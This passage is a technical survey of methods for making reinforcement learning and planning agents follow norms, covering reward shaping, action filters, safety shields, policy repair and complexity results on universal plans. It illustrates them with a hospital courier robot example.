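Schmitt compared building norms into a planning model with building them into the rewards. He used FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes, and earns a reward of 1 only on arrival. In his version, the agent slips sideways 20% of the time. A second figure, the traverser, moves along a fixed route, and some cracked tiles break if both the agent and the traverser stand on them.

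Two of the norms are static prohibitions or duties tied to the map, and two depend on the traverser. Each pair includes a contrary-to-duty obligation:

- The agent should not move from a safe tile, one with no hole beside it, to an unsafe one. If it is on an unsafe tile, it should step back onto a safe one.
- The agent should not share a tile with the traverser. If it does, it should keep going straight.

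The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. During training, a planner can override its choices. The planner minimises violations of the most important norms first, but its model is deliberately incomplete, since it assumes that the agent never slips and that the traverser stays where it is. After training, the agent acts on its learned values alone. On one 4 × 4 level, Schmitt trained 100 policies for each set of norms and ran each policy 100 times, with these averages per run:

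| Norms in the planner | Reached the goal | Met the traverser | Failed to go straight | Left a safe tile | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 2.76 | 1.38 |
| Traverser | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.72 | 1.34 |
| Safe tiles | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 2.29 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 2.28 | 0.37 |

The agent learned the static norms well. Failures to return per exit fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so having fewer occasions to breach the contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't fully explain the fall in breaches. The safer path also brought more agents to the goal, but it led them into the traverser's way more often, and the traverser norms did almost nothing to prevent this.

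With the traverser norms on a 6 × 4 level, the planner turned back whenever the traverser blocked the path. The share of runs that reached the goal fell from 0.32 to 0.13, and meetings did not decrease. On a 7 × 4 level where the agent and the traverser approach each other, the same norms, combined with a norm about moving towards the goal, cut meetings from 0.64 to 0.02 per run. However, only 0.23 of those runs succeeded, compared with 0.41 for an agent that lacked these norms and consulted the faulty planner only some of the time.

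Shaped rewards don't depend on the planner's model, because the learner experiences the traverser's real movements. Schmitt tested two kinds. The first is *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s), higher for more lawful states, and adds

```
F(s, a, s') = γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)
```

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over a whole run, the potentials in between cancel out. If all final states have potential 0, only the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can change that. The best policy is therefore the same as before. This guarantee is useful for speeding up learning, but it is the wrong one for a norm that is meant to change what the agent does. A potential that looks at one state also can't express the two contrary-to-duty obligations, since "failed to return" involves two successive positions.

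The second kind replaces Φ(s) with a negative score for all violations in the run so far. It covers contrary-to-duty obligations but loses the guarantee. It also gives an agent that has already committed violations a small reward for each further step without a new one. If the score stays at −v, the agent receives −γv + v, which is 0.01v at γ = 0.99. Schmitt describes the discount as a slight punishment on every action, but the printed formula has the opposite sign.

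Despite this, shaping on the full history handled the traverser better than the planner had. On an 8 × 8 level where the planner already used all the norms, it raised the share of successful runs from 0.56 to 0.74 and cut meetings from 0.40 to 0.22 per run. On another 7 × 4 level, it cut meetings from 0.46 to 0.14 and raised success from 0.30 to 0.40, but the agent left safe tiles more often, 6.22 times per run instead of 4.14. The agent also failed to return 1.00 times per run instead of 0.82, although the share of exits without a return fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.16.

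## Checking and repairing actions during execution

Schmitt's planner corrected the agent only during training. A designer can also keep checking the agent's actions after training, which helps when a rule is added later. For example, the hospital might introduce Rule 1 after its courier robot has been trained only for speed. Retraining takes time, and the robot has to keep making deliveries in the meantime.

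### Filtering the next action

The simplest check vetoes any action proposed by the policy that would break a rule. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes Ronald Arkin's 2009 "ethical governor" for lethal autonomous systems as a filter of this kind. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues built a similar component for reinforcement learning agents that checks each candidate action against a set of norms. Adam and Eiter (2025) object in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* that this component ignores violations by later actions.

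To see why later actions matter, add a corridor D to the courier's map. The robot can drive into D from the pharmacy, and the only exit from D leads into the ward. In the certain version of the problem, a courier trained for speed has learned these values:

| Action at the pharmacy | Actions needed to reach R, as learned |
|---|---|
| Move to W | 2 |
| Move to D | 3 |
| Wait one step, then go through W | 3 |
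| Move to A | 4 |

The filter blocks the move to W, so the robot turns to its next choices, moving to D and waiting, which are tied. If it breaks the tie in favour of moving, it enters D, which the filter allows because D is not the ward. The only action available from D leads into W. The filter must then either let the robot break Rule 1 or leave it without an action, although the robot could have taken the detour one step earlier.

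### Computing a shield

A *shield* avoids this by blocking any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They treat safety as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks outcomes. The shield keeps the agent in the states from which it can avoid a violation whatever outcomes the environment picks.

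To find those states, a program starts with all the permitted states and shrinks the set:

```
Z0 = all permitted states
Z1 = states in Z0 with an action whose outcomes all lie in Z0
Z2 = states in Z1 with an action whose outcomes all lie in Z1
...
stop when a round removes nothing
```

The shield then allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in the final set. The rounds must end because each one either removes a state or is the last. For the courier, they go as follows:

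| Round | Certain version | Uncertain version |
|---|---|---|
| Start, without W | P, A, B, C, D, R | P, A, B, C, D, R |
| 1 | removes D | removes A and D |
| 2 | removes nothing | removes nothing |
| Actions allowed at P | wait, move to A | wait |

R stays in the set because the robot can send a notice there without leaving the room. One round is enough on this map. If D consisted of two stretches in a row, the first round would remove the stretch next to the ward and the second would remove the other. The method therefore finds dead ends of any length.

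In the uncertain version, the only action at A may end in the ward, so the shield removes A too. It then allows the robot only to wait at the pharmacy, so the robot complies with Rule 1 but never delivers. The computation does not rule this out, because a shield's set of states need not contain a goal, whereas the search for a strong solution builds its set outwards from the goal. The shield removes D only because the model has no action for standing still there. If the model had one, the shield would let the robot drive into D and stay.

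Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate planning ahead with a water tank that must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield blocks opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100.

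They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would risk a violation whatever the agent did next. Both this result and the safety guarantee depend on the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield no longer has to prevent violations. A shield therefore gives no more protection than a compiled plan against a slip the designer left out of the model.

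A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, if possible the next in the agent's own ranking. Alshiekh and colleagues see a big advantage in the second arrangement, because it works with a fixed policy that doesn't know about the shield.

For the courier, however, that arrangement fails even in the version without uncertainty. With W and D blocked, the robot's next-ranked action is to wait, and since nothing changes, it keeps waiting. It ranks waiting above the detour only because it learned the value of waiting when the ward was open. If it trains with the shield in place, it learns that the detour takes 4 actions if it leaves at once and 5 if it waits a step first, so it sets off. Adding a shield to a fixed policy keeps the robot safe, but the robot may then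 take actions that make little sense when its first choice is blocked.

Shields also enforce only *safety* properties, which are rules whose every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot then be undone. Rule 1 is a safety property. Rule 2 is not one for a robot on permanent duty, because the robot can always report later, but adding a deadline, such as requiring a notice within two actions of entering, makes it one. Dargasz instead divides the work between two methods. Her simulated delivery agent crosses a narrow bridge, must not push people into the river, and ought to rescue anyone who has fallen in. She assigns the prohibition to techniques such as shielding and the rescue to a separately trained policy, since blocking actions does not rescue anyone.

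### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, respond to overcautious shields by comparing risks. They define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Their δ-shield, with δ between 0 and 1, allows action a when

```
δ · risk(a)  ≤  the lowest risk of any action in this state
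```

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action to take. Jansen and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk, by contrast, can leave an agent with no allowed action.

In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, the δ-shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a large maze with four ghosts, it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from slowly encircling Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

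The uncertain courier can wait at the pharmacy at no risk, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 0 and the detour fails at every δ above 0. If the courier had to leave at once, the lowest risk would be 0.1, on the detour. Any δ above 0.1 would block the ward and D and allow the detour, which is what the hospital wants. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily when an agent stops making progress. This doesn't help a courier that can wait, because the detour passes only at δ = 0, when the ward passes too.

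Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed limit and add a fallback. Their shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of safety is within κ of the best. With h = 1, it would be a next-action filter again and would let the robot into D. With a longer horizon, it suits the uncertain courier:

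| Action at P | Risk | Ordinary shield | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Fixed limit, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | allows | allows | allows |
| Move to A | 0.1 | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Move to D | 1 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Move to W | 1 | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The shield applies the limit separately in each state, without counting the risk the robot has already taken. Makarova and Abbas's filter has the same flaw. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows both the detour and the risky shortcut from B, and a robot that takes both enters the ward with probability 0.28.

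Brorholt and colleagues focus mainly on agents that don't know the probabilities in advance. Their shield estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and narrows it as the agent collects more data. If an action's risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. The robust shield can prevent its own improvement. If it blocks a courier from moving from A to B, the courier collects no data on how often it slips there, so the range stays wide and the move stays blocked.

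Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield design can keep the overall probability within the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone in every MDP. Their proof can be applied to the hospital example. Suppose the courier starts in the east wing or the west wing with equal probability, can go through the ward or around it from either, and may enter the ward on at most half its deliveries. A policy that uses the ward only from the east or only from the west meets the limit, but one that uses it from both sides does not. In a run that starts in the east, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the west. Blocking the ward from either side therefore interferes with an acceptable policy, while blocking it from neither lets the unacceptable one through.

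The risks a shield allows must therefore be fixed in advance. Heck and colleagues start with an ordinary shield and add, one at a time, choices that the agent has tried to make. They keep an addition only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. They can do this from a log file or between runs, but not during a run. A shield that updated during a run would allow the ward from the east in every eastern run and from the west in every western run.

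They compared such shields in simulation, using agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. The first number in each pair is the probability of a violation, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Task | Limit | No shield | Ordinary shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield extended between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
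| Serving requests on a battery | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |

The additive δ-shield tests the difference between risks instead of their ratio, so a riskless option doesn't rule out everything else. In these three cases it either blocked as much as the ordinary shield or blocked nothing. But it did better with an agent that moved the drone at random, allowing 84% of choices, against 72% for the shield extended between runs, while staying well within the limit. The original δ-shield blocked every risky choice in all the tests because some policy always had zero risk, which is also why it stops the courier.

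For the courier with a limit of 0.2, a shield of this kind could allow the detour and block a policy that always goes through the ward on purpose. But because it evaluates probabilities, it could also allow a policy that goes through the ward on purpose one time in nine. Like the constrained MDP, it limits how often the robot enters the ward, whether or not the entry is deliberate.

### Repairing a policy with a short plan

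Filters and shields limit which actions an agent may take, but the policy that chooses among them may have no good alternative to a blocked action. A designer can instead add a component that changes what the agent does next. Methnani, Antoniades and Theodorou (2022), in *The AWKWARD Real-Time Adjustment of Reactive Planning*, combine a reactive planner with a module that holds the social norms. Each time the agent completes a behaviour, the module checks whether it has violated a norm. If it has, the module changes the agent's plan until the social situation ends, then restores the original.

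One test of this approach used the first ten minutes of the video game DOTA2, where one player should leave gold for an ally. When the module banned the bot from "farming" gold, the bot's wealth fell behind the ally's, whereas the two had kept pace without the module. Checking after the behaviour works for a norm about sharing, which the agent can still follow after a poor start, but it is too late for Rule 1.

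Adam and Eiter compute the change with a planner. They define a *policy fix* for an agent that has a trained policy π and has broken a new norm. The fix is the policy that minimises the total penalty for further violations if the environment behaves in the worst possible way. Among policies with equal penalties, it is the one closest to π's ranking of actions. Looking ahead to the end of the task would take too long, so they compute a *k-policy fix*, which covers only the next k actions. The agent carries out one or more of these actions, and the planner then computes a new fix.

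The planner uses answer set programming, as Tummala and Inclezan's does. One part of the program proposes k actions, and the other checks them against every possible behaviour of the environment. The result is a *conformant* plan, which works without any observation during execution. If every plan breaks a norm, the planner picks the one with the lowest penalty. It can therefore still guide the agent after a breach, for example by adding a notice to the nurse if failing to notify the nurse also carries a penalty.

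In the certain version, the courier needs k = 2. With k = 1, moving to D and moving to A both seem harmless, and the trained ranking places D higher. With k = 2, the planner finds that D leads into the ward. It must also rule out waiting, which violates nothing and ranks above the detour. Adam and Eiter also met this problem, and in one of their test domains they penalise plans that return to an earlier state. A dead end two stretches long would require k = 3, so the designer must know roughly how long the dead ends are, whereas a shield determines this automatically.

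The uncertain version exposes a weakness in planning for the worst case. In the worst case, the detour and the short route each lead to one entry into the ward. If the robot is not allowed to wait, the two routes tie under the definition, and because ties are broken in favour of the trained policy, the robot goes through the ward every time. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter give earlier violations more weight, which would favour the detour, but for a reason unrelated to how likely the slip is.

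They tested the method in three domains. In Gardener, an agent crosses a grid with walls to reach a target and learns only afterwards that it must not trample plants or frogs. The frogs move at random. In Pac-Man, a "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which normally earns points. The table gives averages per run for the largest Gardener grid, 100 by 100 cells, and the largest Pac-Man maze. The planner considered only cells within three steps of the agent.

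| | Trained policy alone | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, plants only: killed | 11.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Time per step | – | 0.18 s | 0.28 s |
| Gardener, plants and frogs: killed | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Time per step | – | 0.28 s | 1.44 s |
| Pac-Man: ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Games won | 81% | 76% | 83% |

Adam and Eiter say that the filter by Neufeld and colleagues amounts to their own method with k = 1, so the middle column also shows what a next-action filter achieves. In Pac-Man it achieves nearly everything, because Pac-Man can usually avoid a ghost by turning away at the last moment. Looking further ahead mainly helps him win. In Gardener, a quarter of the cells are walls, and an agent that looks only one step ahead can probably walk into a passage with a plant blocking the far end, much as the courier drives into D.

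More computation did not always improve results. When the planner considered cells within five steps and k was 6, Pac-Man ate 0.03 ghosts per game and won 88% of the time. No version of the planner took more than 54 milliseconds on average in Pac-Man. In Gardener with frogs, the planner took 6.5 seconds per step with the same settings, after 55 seconds of preparation, and the agent killed slightly more plants and frogs than with the smaller window. Carrying out two actions before planning again halved the time per step and made little difference to the number killed.

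The third domain is a network router with room for 18 packages of data. One new norm forbids keeping news for more than ten time steps, and another forbids discarding government content less than twenty steps old. Over five simulated scenarios, a fix with k = 3 reduced violations of the first norm from 5,290 to 370 and of the second from 287 to 88. The 88 remaining violations all occurred in one scenario, where so much government content arrived that the router had to discard some of it early. The number of requests the router could answer from its store fell in only one scenario, from 10 to 7.

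These comparisons all use a policy trained without the new norms. They show that a fix is much better than leaving the policy unchanged, which is the choice an operator faces when a norm first takes effect. They don't measure how much compliance or reward the agent loses compared with retraining, so an operator can't use them to decide how long to rely on the fix.

### Swapping one step or rebuilding the task list

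Muñoz-Avila and colleagues study agents that start from a list of tasks instead of a policy and may depart from that list on moral grounds, which they call "moral rebellion". A simulated rescue vehicle moves on a 20 by 20 grid with five victims, and the user has told it to save one of them. Any victim the vehicle does not reach within 45 time units is lost. Entering any of the grid's five hazard zones breaks a norm.

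They ran five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent saved the assigned victim, when entering a hazard zone cost no extra time:

| Agent | Avoids hazards | Stops for other victims | Change to the task list | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | none | 100% |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | rebuilds it | 63% |
| Deontic | yes | no | swaps the next action | 81% |
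| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | rebuilds it | 51% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes, if it can still save the assigned victim | rebuilds it | 81% |

The three agents that avoid hazards never entered one. The deontic agent failed to save 19% of its assigned victims because it avoided hazards. In a second set of runs, each step into a hazard zone took five extra time units. The amoral agent then saved 73% of its assigned victims, while the deontic agent still saved 81%, because the shorter route through the hazards now took longer.

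The deontic agent replaces its next action with one that leads to a better state and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. This would work poorly for the courier, whose list is *move(P, W), move(W, R)*. Replacing the first action gives *move(P, A), move(W, R)*, and the second action is impossible from A. An agent that rebuilds the list from A gets the rest of the detour. The rescue vehicle's 81% suggests that its program works out the remaining moves from the vehicle's current position, though the printed rule doesn't include this step.

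The results don't show whether agents that rebuild their lists do better. The deontic and dutiful agents saved the assigned victim equally often. They also differ in more than the method of repair, since only the agents that rebuild their lists stop for other victims. A fair test would need an agent that replans its route around hazards and does nothing else.

The comparison between the utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents is more informative. Both avoid hazards and rebuild their lists, but before stopping for another victim, the dutiful agent checks that it can still reach the assigned one in time. It saved the assigned victim far more often and saved more victims overall, 1.54 per run against 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit the check, but part of the gain may come from the dutiful agent's limit of one extra rescue per mission. Still, the check protects the task much as a shield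 enforces a rule, by rejecting a step that looks good now if it would put the assigned victim out of reach.

### Temporal formulas in sequence models

A language model that controls an agent can propose actions like any other policy, so checking each proposed command against a written rule is another next-action filter and fails at D for the same reason. A designer who has a formula for the whole run can try to build it into the model instead.

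Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Their models do not produce text. They learn from recorded runs to predict the next state, action or reward, much as a language model predicts the next word. During training, the program samples complete runs from the model and uses an automaton to estimate the probability p that they satisfy an LTLf formula. The model then minimises

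```
α · (−log p)  +  (1 − α) · (prediction error)
```

where α sets how much the formula counts. The automaton gives a graded answer instead of a plain yes or no, so that the training method can tell which small changes to the model would raise p.

The test used a grid with bombs and goals. The harder of the two formulas was G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, which means "never touch a bomb, and eventually reach a goal". The Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every run without the formula or with α at 0.4 or below. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it satisfied the formula in every run. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Its best setting raised the share of runs that satisfied the formula from 1.8% to 4.7%, and it still hit a bomb in 65% of runs. Even with the easier formula, G ¬bomb, it hit a bomb in 47% of runs, down from 65%.

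Unlike a shield, this method needs no model of the environment, and it accepts formulas with "eventually", which shields can't enforce. But it only makes violations less likely, and the designer can't predict by how much before testing. The results come from one small grid, and Ansarifard and colleagues don't know why the two models responded so differently.

They point out that most work on language models applies such constraints later, by steering the output as the model generates it, and they leave this option for future research. Steering an agent this way would need care, because a Trajectory Transformer generates predicted states as well as actions. In a text, the words are the output, so a program that blocks a forbidden word enforces the rule. But if the designer blocked the state at(W), the courier would only stop predicting that it might slip into the ward, and would still slip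 as often as before. The program would have to act as a shield, restricting only the actions and using a model of where each one can lead.

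## The cost of computing and storing plans and policies

A designer has to allow for the time needed to find a solution, the memory needed to store it, and the time needed to choose each action during execution. Reducing one of these usually increases another. Computing a shield takes time before the robot sets out, whereas Adam and Eiter's planner runs between actions.

| What the robot carries | Work before it sets out | Storage | Work at each step |
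|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed plan | One search from the initial state | One entry per action | Read the next entry |
| A table with an action for every state | A search that covers every state | One row per state | Find the row for the current state |
| A planner | None | The planner and the problem description | A complete search |

For the courier, all of these are small. The detour has four entries, and the policy that also follows Rule 2 has eight rows. But each true-or-false fact in the description doubles the number of possible states, so a hospital described by 30 such facts has more than a billion possible states.

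A fixed plan isn't always short either. A robot that has to try every setting of a lock with n switches needs about 2^n actions. *Macros*, which are names for sequences of actions or of other macros, can shorten such a plan. If the first macro stands for two actions and each later one for two copies of the macro before it, the tenth stands for 1,024 actions. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson treat a policy as another way to compress plans, since it stores one for every state from which the agent can reach the goal. They found that neither form can replace the other in general, because a compact policy may contain plans that have no compact macro form, and a problem may have a compact macro plan from every starting state but no compact policy.

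### The universal-planning debate

In 1989, *AI Magazine* published an exchange about whether a robot could carry a universal plan, Schoppers's term for a stored policy that covers every state. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, ignored the cost of computing such a policy and asked only how much room it would take. Suppose the robot has n true-or-false sensors and a outputs, one for each basic action. There are 2^n combinations of sensor readings, and for each of them the policy selects one of 2^a combinations of outputs. Ginsberg compared the number of such policies with the number of electronic circuits that have g gates:

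```
policies  =  (2^a)^(2^n)
circuits  ≤  16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

Each gate has two inputs and can be one of 16 types. Each of the 2g gate inputs and a outputs connects to one of g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with g gates. If g is too small, there are fewer circuits than policies, so most policies have no circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that a typical policy needs on the order of 2^n gates. Solving for g with a single output gives a somewhat lower figure, roughly 2^n/(2n), which still grows exponentially with n. The solution is about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and 12 trillion for 50.

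This count covers every possible function from readings to actions, most of which follow no pattern. Ginsberg therefore also had to argue that useful policies are irregular. One of his examples was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but it used sensors made for the purpose, including one that reported how much of the word was finished.

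Ginsberg also discussed Schoppers's example of a baby knocking over a robot's blocks. He pointed out that a person whose blocks kept moving would try something new, such as carrying two blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and that the right choice might depend on whose baby it was. He accepted that an agent could prepare for likely situations, and he thought stored reactions might suffice for walking or playing a video game. For everything else, he wanted the agent to think when the situation arose.

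*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a stored policy as a trade of space for time, since it takes up memory but shortens the average response. Schoppers considered both extremes of this trade undesirable and defended using more space than Ginsberg would allow. He later objected in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that the count treats sensors as independent. Sensors in a world of blocks are dependent, because a block with another on top of it can't also be clear.

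Schoppers recalculated the size of a policy from the number w of possible world states. On average, a policy still grows in proportion to w/log w, which is not much better than one entry per state. But his universal plans for N blocks grew only as N^3, although there are about N^N states. For nine blocks, N^3 is 729 and N^N is about 387 million. He attributed the difference to variables, because a rule such as "if some block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every block that x could be.

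Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same count would show vision to be impossible, since an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image also needs an exponentially large circuit. Real tasks have structure, and an agent with a little memory can exploit it. To make the point he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks:

1. Mark the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
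2. Find another block with the same letter and mark it.
3. Move anything on top of that block to the table.
4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move the first mark up one block and repeat, until there is nothing left to copy.

Blockhead stores only the positions of five marks and never represents which blocks are in the way. Its decision circuit has 152 gates, yet Blockhead acts correctly in a world of 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways.

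The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which finds a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. In Chapman's program, this system read the positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg could have objected, as he did to Nilsson's sensors, that it performs much of the computation. But finding an object and comparing two positions are general abilities that many tasks need, whereas a sensor for the finished part of "fruitcake" is useful for only one. Blockhead is therefore a good answer to the fruitcake example, but not to the baby example, because nobody has a short list of rules for everything a person might try.

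*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes policies that specify an action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Ginsberg's original article had already accepted storing such results. The remaining dispute was over how much of a complete policy an agent could practically store.

### Why a policy can't always be small and fast

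Jonsson and Bäckström replaced the argument about typical domains with a theorem. For a given set of actions and a goal, they consider three properties of a universal plan:

- It is *small* if the program and its working memory take an amount of space polynomial in the size of the problem description.
- It is *fast* if it chooses each action in polynomial time.
- It is *acceptance-complete* if it reaches the goal, in finitely many steps, from every state where this is possible.

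They prove that some planning problems have no universal plan with all three properties unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP, and it collapses if all the classes above some level are the same. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse.

A universal plan is easy to construct if it can be any size. The designer computes a shortest plan from every state, keeps the first action of each plan, and arranges these actions in a tree that tests one fact at each level. With n facts, the robot finds its next action after n tests, but the tree may have 2^n leaves.

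If the robot doesn't have to act quickly, it can carry a planner instead. At every step, it computes a shortest plan from the current state, performs the first action and discards the rest. The planner's size doesn't depend on the problem, and it can work in polynomial memory, but choosing a single action may take exponential time.

The planner has to find *shortest* plans. Suppose the courier's planner accepts any valid plan and, at the pharmacy, returns one that starts with *wait* and then takes the detour. The robot waits, is still in the same state, computes the same plan and waits again, forever. With shortest plans, each action brings the robot one action closer to its goal.

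To prove that a universal plan can't always have all three properties, Jonsson and Bäckström use 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies them all. They turn every formula with n variables into a planning problem:

1. There are at most (2n)^3 = 8n^3 possible clauses. Each gets a fact that records whether it is satisfied, and each variable gets two facts, "set to true" and "set to false".
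2. One kind of action gives a value to a variable that has none yet. Another kind marks a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has the right value.
3. The goal is to have every possible clause marked.
4. The initial state contains the formula. Clauses that don't occur in it are marked from the start, and those that do occur are unmarked.

The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Every action makes a new fact true and none makes a fact false, so a run ends after at most 8n^3 + 2n actions. The actions and the goal are the same for all formulas with n variables, so one universal plan would cover them all. If that plan were small, fast and acceptance-complete, a computer could decide whether any such formula is satisfiable in polynomial time by starting in the state for that formula, following the plan and checking whether it reports success. The polynomial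 hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, by a 1982 theorem of Karp and Lipton.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no universal plan for these problems can be small, fast and acceptance-complete, however much time is spent computing it in advance. Using variables, as Schoppers did, does not avoid this limit, because the theorem covers every way of writing the policy down. The actions in these problems have at most two preconditions and no deletions, so structure in the actions alone does not guarantee a small policy.

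The theorem is compatible with Blockhead because it concerns the worst case over many domains. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding some plan for a blocks problem is easy, for instance by first putting every block on the table, while finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Under a similar assumption, Bart Selman proved in 1994 that small, fast universal plans can't always produce shortest plans for blocks. Blockhead avoids this difficulty by not looking for shortest plans.

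Letting plans make random choices partly solves this problem. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström prove that a restricted but still PSPACE-complete class of problems has small universal plans that use random numbers and make each choice quickly. The robot may still need to make a very large number of choices. In tests against Graphplan, an ordinary planner, neither approach was consistently faster.

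### Worst-case costs and what a constraint adds

Bylander (1994) proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. To see why polynomial memory is enough, suppose a program must decide whether state t is reachable from state s in at most N actions. It tries each possible halfway state m and checks whether m is reachable from s, and t from m, in at most N/2 actions each. With n facts, N never needs to exceed 2^n, so the program halves N at most n times and stores only a few states at each level. It may take exponential time, but it reuses the same memory.

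The class EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2^n steps for an input of size n, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) steps. Aminof and colleagues credit Jussi Rintanen (2004) with proving that strong planning is EXPTIME-complete. When the goal is an LTLf formula, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, attribute this result to De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) and extend it to goals that arrive during execution.

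A conformant planner, whose plans must work without observation, has to track the set of states the robot might be in. Recording such a set takes up to 2^n bits, one for each state. Applying the halfway method to these sets shows that exponential memory is enough.

For an MDP that lists its states one by one, the linear program with occupancy measures has one variable for each state-action pair, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. If the MDP is described by facts instead, the same program may be exponentially large. No method can avoid exponential time in general, because solving such MDPs is at least as hard as strong planning. A strong planning problem can be translated into an MDP by giving every possible outcome a positive probability and adding a clock that counts to 2^n. A strong solution exists exactly when some policy has probability 1 of reaching the goal before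 the clock runs out.

A limit on expected cost adds only one constraint to the linear program, so constrained MDPs remain easy to solve if the policy may be random. Requiring a deterministic policy makes them hard. Suppose the courier's round passes ten wards, and the robot can go through or around each. Going through a ward saves some minutes but disturbs some patients, and the hospital limits the total number disturbed. Choosing the best set of wards is then the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard. If the robot may choose at random, it can rank the wards by minutes saved per patient disturbed and go through them in that order until the next would exceed the limit. It then goes through that ward with the probability that brings the expected number of patients disturbed up to the limit.

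| Problem | Size measured in | Worst case | What a constraint adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Facts and actions | PSPACE-complete | Each monitor atom doubles the possible states |
| Strong planning | Facts and actions | EXPTIME-complete | Each monitor atom doubles the possible states |
| Conformant planning | Facts and actions | Exponential memory is enough | Each monitor atom doubles the states and squares the number of sets of states |
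| Strong planning for an LTLf goal | Length of the formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | Each further formula multiplies the states by the size of its automaton |
| MDP with a list of states | States and actions | Polynomial time | A temporal rule multiplies the states by the size of its automaton |
| MDP described by facts | Facts and actions | EXPTIME-complete | Each monitor atom doubles the possible states |
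| Constrained MDP with a list of states, random policy | States and actions | Polynomial time | Each cost limit adds one line to the linear program |
| Constrained MDP with a list of states, deterministic policy | States and actions | NP-hard | A single cost limit is enough to make it hard |

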